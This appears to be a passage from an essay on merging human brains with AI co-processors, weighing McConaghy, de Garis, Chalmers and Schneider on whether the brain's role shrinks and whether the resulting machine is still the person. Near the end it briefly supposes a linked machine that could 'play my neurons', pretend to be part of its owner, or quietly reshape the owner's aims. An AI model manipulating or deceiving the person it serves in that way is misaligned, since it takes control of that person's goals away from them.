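Trent McConaghy, who co-founded the blockchain project Ocean Protocol, expects people to become entirely machine by a less dramatic path. In a 2024 interview, published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he imagines someone with a "silicon co-processor" connected to their brain. At first it has perhaps a tenth of the brain's power. But customers want to think faster and make more money, so companies sell them higher-bandwidth links and stronger processors. The co-processor matches the brain's power, then becomes 10, 100 and 1,000 times as powerful. When the person's body is dying at 90, they disconnect the old brain, which McConaghy compares to clipping a fingernail.

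If the machine part of the hybrid has *k* times the brain's power, the brain's share of the total is 1/(1 + *k*). That share is 50 percent when *k* is 1, 9 percent when *k* is 10, and 0.1 percent when *k* is 1,000.

In the interview, the person loses the biological brain only at death. McConaghy's slides for the talk *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* put more weight on competition. They predict that the market and the risk from AI will push people from a "bio+silicon stack" to a "pure silicon stack". Someone whose machine half works as well without the brain may see little reason to wait until 90 to give it up.

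The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix used a similar argument to predict that people would get brain chips in the first place. According to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference that a colleague would get one first and that the advantages of integration would be "hard to compete with". An office worker whose rival has an implant therefore has a good reason to want one too. But the same competitive pressure would favor leaving the brain out as soon as machines did better without it.

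The AI researcher Hugo de Garis made an earlier and more extreme version of the argument about shrinking shares. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he estimated that a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, the child would spend about a trillionth of its capacity on human thoughts. De Garis called the result an "artilect in human disguise", where an artilect is a machine of godlike intelligence. In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he described cyborgs as people "converting themselves bit by bit into artilects".

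De Garis got his figure of a trillion by imagining computers that store one bit on every atom, which he thought possible by 2020 if chips kept shrinking at the same rate. Chips didn't shrink nearly that much, but the argument holds for much smaller figures, because a brain that contributes a thousandth of the computing power is still a very minor part of the computer.

The brain's contribution doesn't necessarily become less valuable as its share of the computing falls. The brain could still be an important part of the system, as a conductor is important to an orchestra without making any of its sound.

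### Would the winner still be the person?

Suppose Dave replaces his whole brain with a machine that out-thinks every rival. If he died during the replacement, the machine's success would do him no good.

Chalmers argues that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout the replacement. If each device behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, Dave will go on talking and acting as before. His consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. It could vanish suddenly only if replacing a single neuron, or part of one, ended it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that his color vision was fine. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious mind could be so badly wrong about its own experience.

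Dave's machine might be conscious without being Dave, however. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), offers a separate argument that it would be Dave. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Most people would agree that he survives the first month, and no later month seems more dangerous than the first, so the machine at the end should be Dave too. The weakness of this argument is that small changes can add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

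Schneider is more pessimistic. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she warns that people who enhance themselves may unknowingly end their lives. Microchips might not support consciousness. Even if they do, "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you."

Schneider's main target is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that could run on different computers. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but he climbs out of the scanner with the tumor still in his head, while the android goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be him. Schneider considers also requiring a person to follow a continuous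 path through space and time. Jake's android doesn't, so on this view the scan makes a replacement for Jake but doesn't save him.

Defenders of psychological continuity reply that a person survives as long as their memories, intentions and character form an unbroken chain, whatever material carries it. On that view, Dave has a much better claim to survive than Jake, because his mind never stops or jumps to another place, and no second Dave walks out of the clinic. Schneider's story therefore counts more heavily against emulation than against gradual replacement. But Dave's case would be less clear if the devices sent his thinking by radio to a distant computer, and less clear still if someone saved his old neurons and put them back together.

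Chalmers doesn't think the matter is settled either. He leans toward thinking people could survive even if the process destroyed the original brain all at once, but says he would hesitate to try it.

His arguments also apply to Dave only while each new part does exactly what the old one did. To win a contest against AI, Dave would have to change. A defender of psychological continuity can argue that people already survive large changes, since a woman of 50 has little in common with the girl she was at five, but that change takes 45 years. At a thousand times normal speed, Dave would live through 19 years in a week, and by the end of it his family could barely recognize him.

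Asking the machine whether it is Dave wouldn't help, because a machine that perfectly copied his reactions would say yes whether or not it was. McConaghy likewise thinks his co-processor "will definitely argue that it's you."

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* questions the motive for uploading. Most people want to live on as themselves because they think the self is more than a set of physical and psychological patterns. But the usual argument that someone could survive uploading assumes that the self is only those patterns. If that is true, according to Derek Parfit, whom the paper follows here, survival doesn't matter in the way people suppose. So those who most want to become machines may be relying on a view that undermines their reason for wanting it.

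### Needed or not

Where a person's identity ends up doesn't affect how well the finished machine thinks. If the machine still needs the living brain, the brain's slow speed and narrow link to the rest of the system hold it back. If it works just as well without the brain, it competes as an AI, and the brain gives it no advantage over other AIs. Bostrom's argument about a whole brain prosthesis leads to the second case, because an implant that does all the brain's work is an AI.

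Both halves are less severe than they sound. A system that needs a brain may need it so rarely that the brain's limits seldom matter. A system that competes as an AI may still win if its machine part is the best AI available, though the brain won't be the reason it wins.

The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, put the first half of the dilemma to McConaghy. Rutt suspected that AIs tied to people would lag far behind independent ones, so humanity would have "tamed the skateboard" and done nothing about the Lamborghini. McConaghy agreed that this was a risk, but answered that people control nearly all the world's resources for now, so AIs tied to people might start with far more computing power. That might give the hybrids a lead, but the lead disappears in a comparison that gives both sides the same number of chips.

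The dilemma also arises in Kitamura's model, though only for consent. Kitamura assumes that the brain itself must do any thinking that determines whether a decision is really the person's own. The flow of information between brain and machine can't exceed what the brain can handle, so the person's capacity to consent stays limited however powerful the machine becomes. The same limit would apply to any other task that has to pass through the brain, including solving a problem. Kitamura proposes raising the limit by adding organoids, which count as brain in the model. But the original brain would also have to communicate with the new tissue, and the model sets no limit on that link.

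### A brain that only sets the aims

A possible compromise is for the brain to set the system's goals while the machine does nearly all the reasoning. The human brain already has a similar division of labor. The hypothalamus makes up roughly 0.3 percent of the brain, yet it helps control hunger and thirst, and a hungry person uses the rest of the brain to find food.

That arrangement lasts because the rest of the brain can't function without the hypothalamus. A machine could run well without the human brain connected to it, so something else would have to keep them together.

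The machine would also get better at predicting what the person wants. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 100 hours of the machine's work, and asking takes ten minutes. At 95 percent accuracy, guessing wastes five hours on average, so the machine should ask. At 99.9 percent, guessing wastes an average of six minutes, which is less time than asking takes. The machine should still ask now and then, because people change their minds, but the brain would have less and less to do.

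The machine could also influence the brain. Rutt pointed out that a hostile superintelligence with only words and images has to persuade people, whereas one with a direct link could "play my neurons". McConaghy replied that a machine that had grown up as part of someone would have no reason to hack them, but admitted that it might only be pretending to be part of them. Even a friendly machine might shape its owner's tastes a little every day, as a good teacher does. After ten years, the brain might be passing on aims that the machine had given it.

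The compromise is still possible. Laws could require it, or owners could insist on it, much as shareholders stay in charge of companies whose work they couldn't do themselves. If the brain intervened only a few times a year, keeping it would hardly slow the machine, so rivals who dropped their brains would gain very little. But the brain could then improve the machine's results only through those few interventions.
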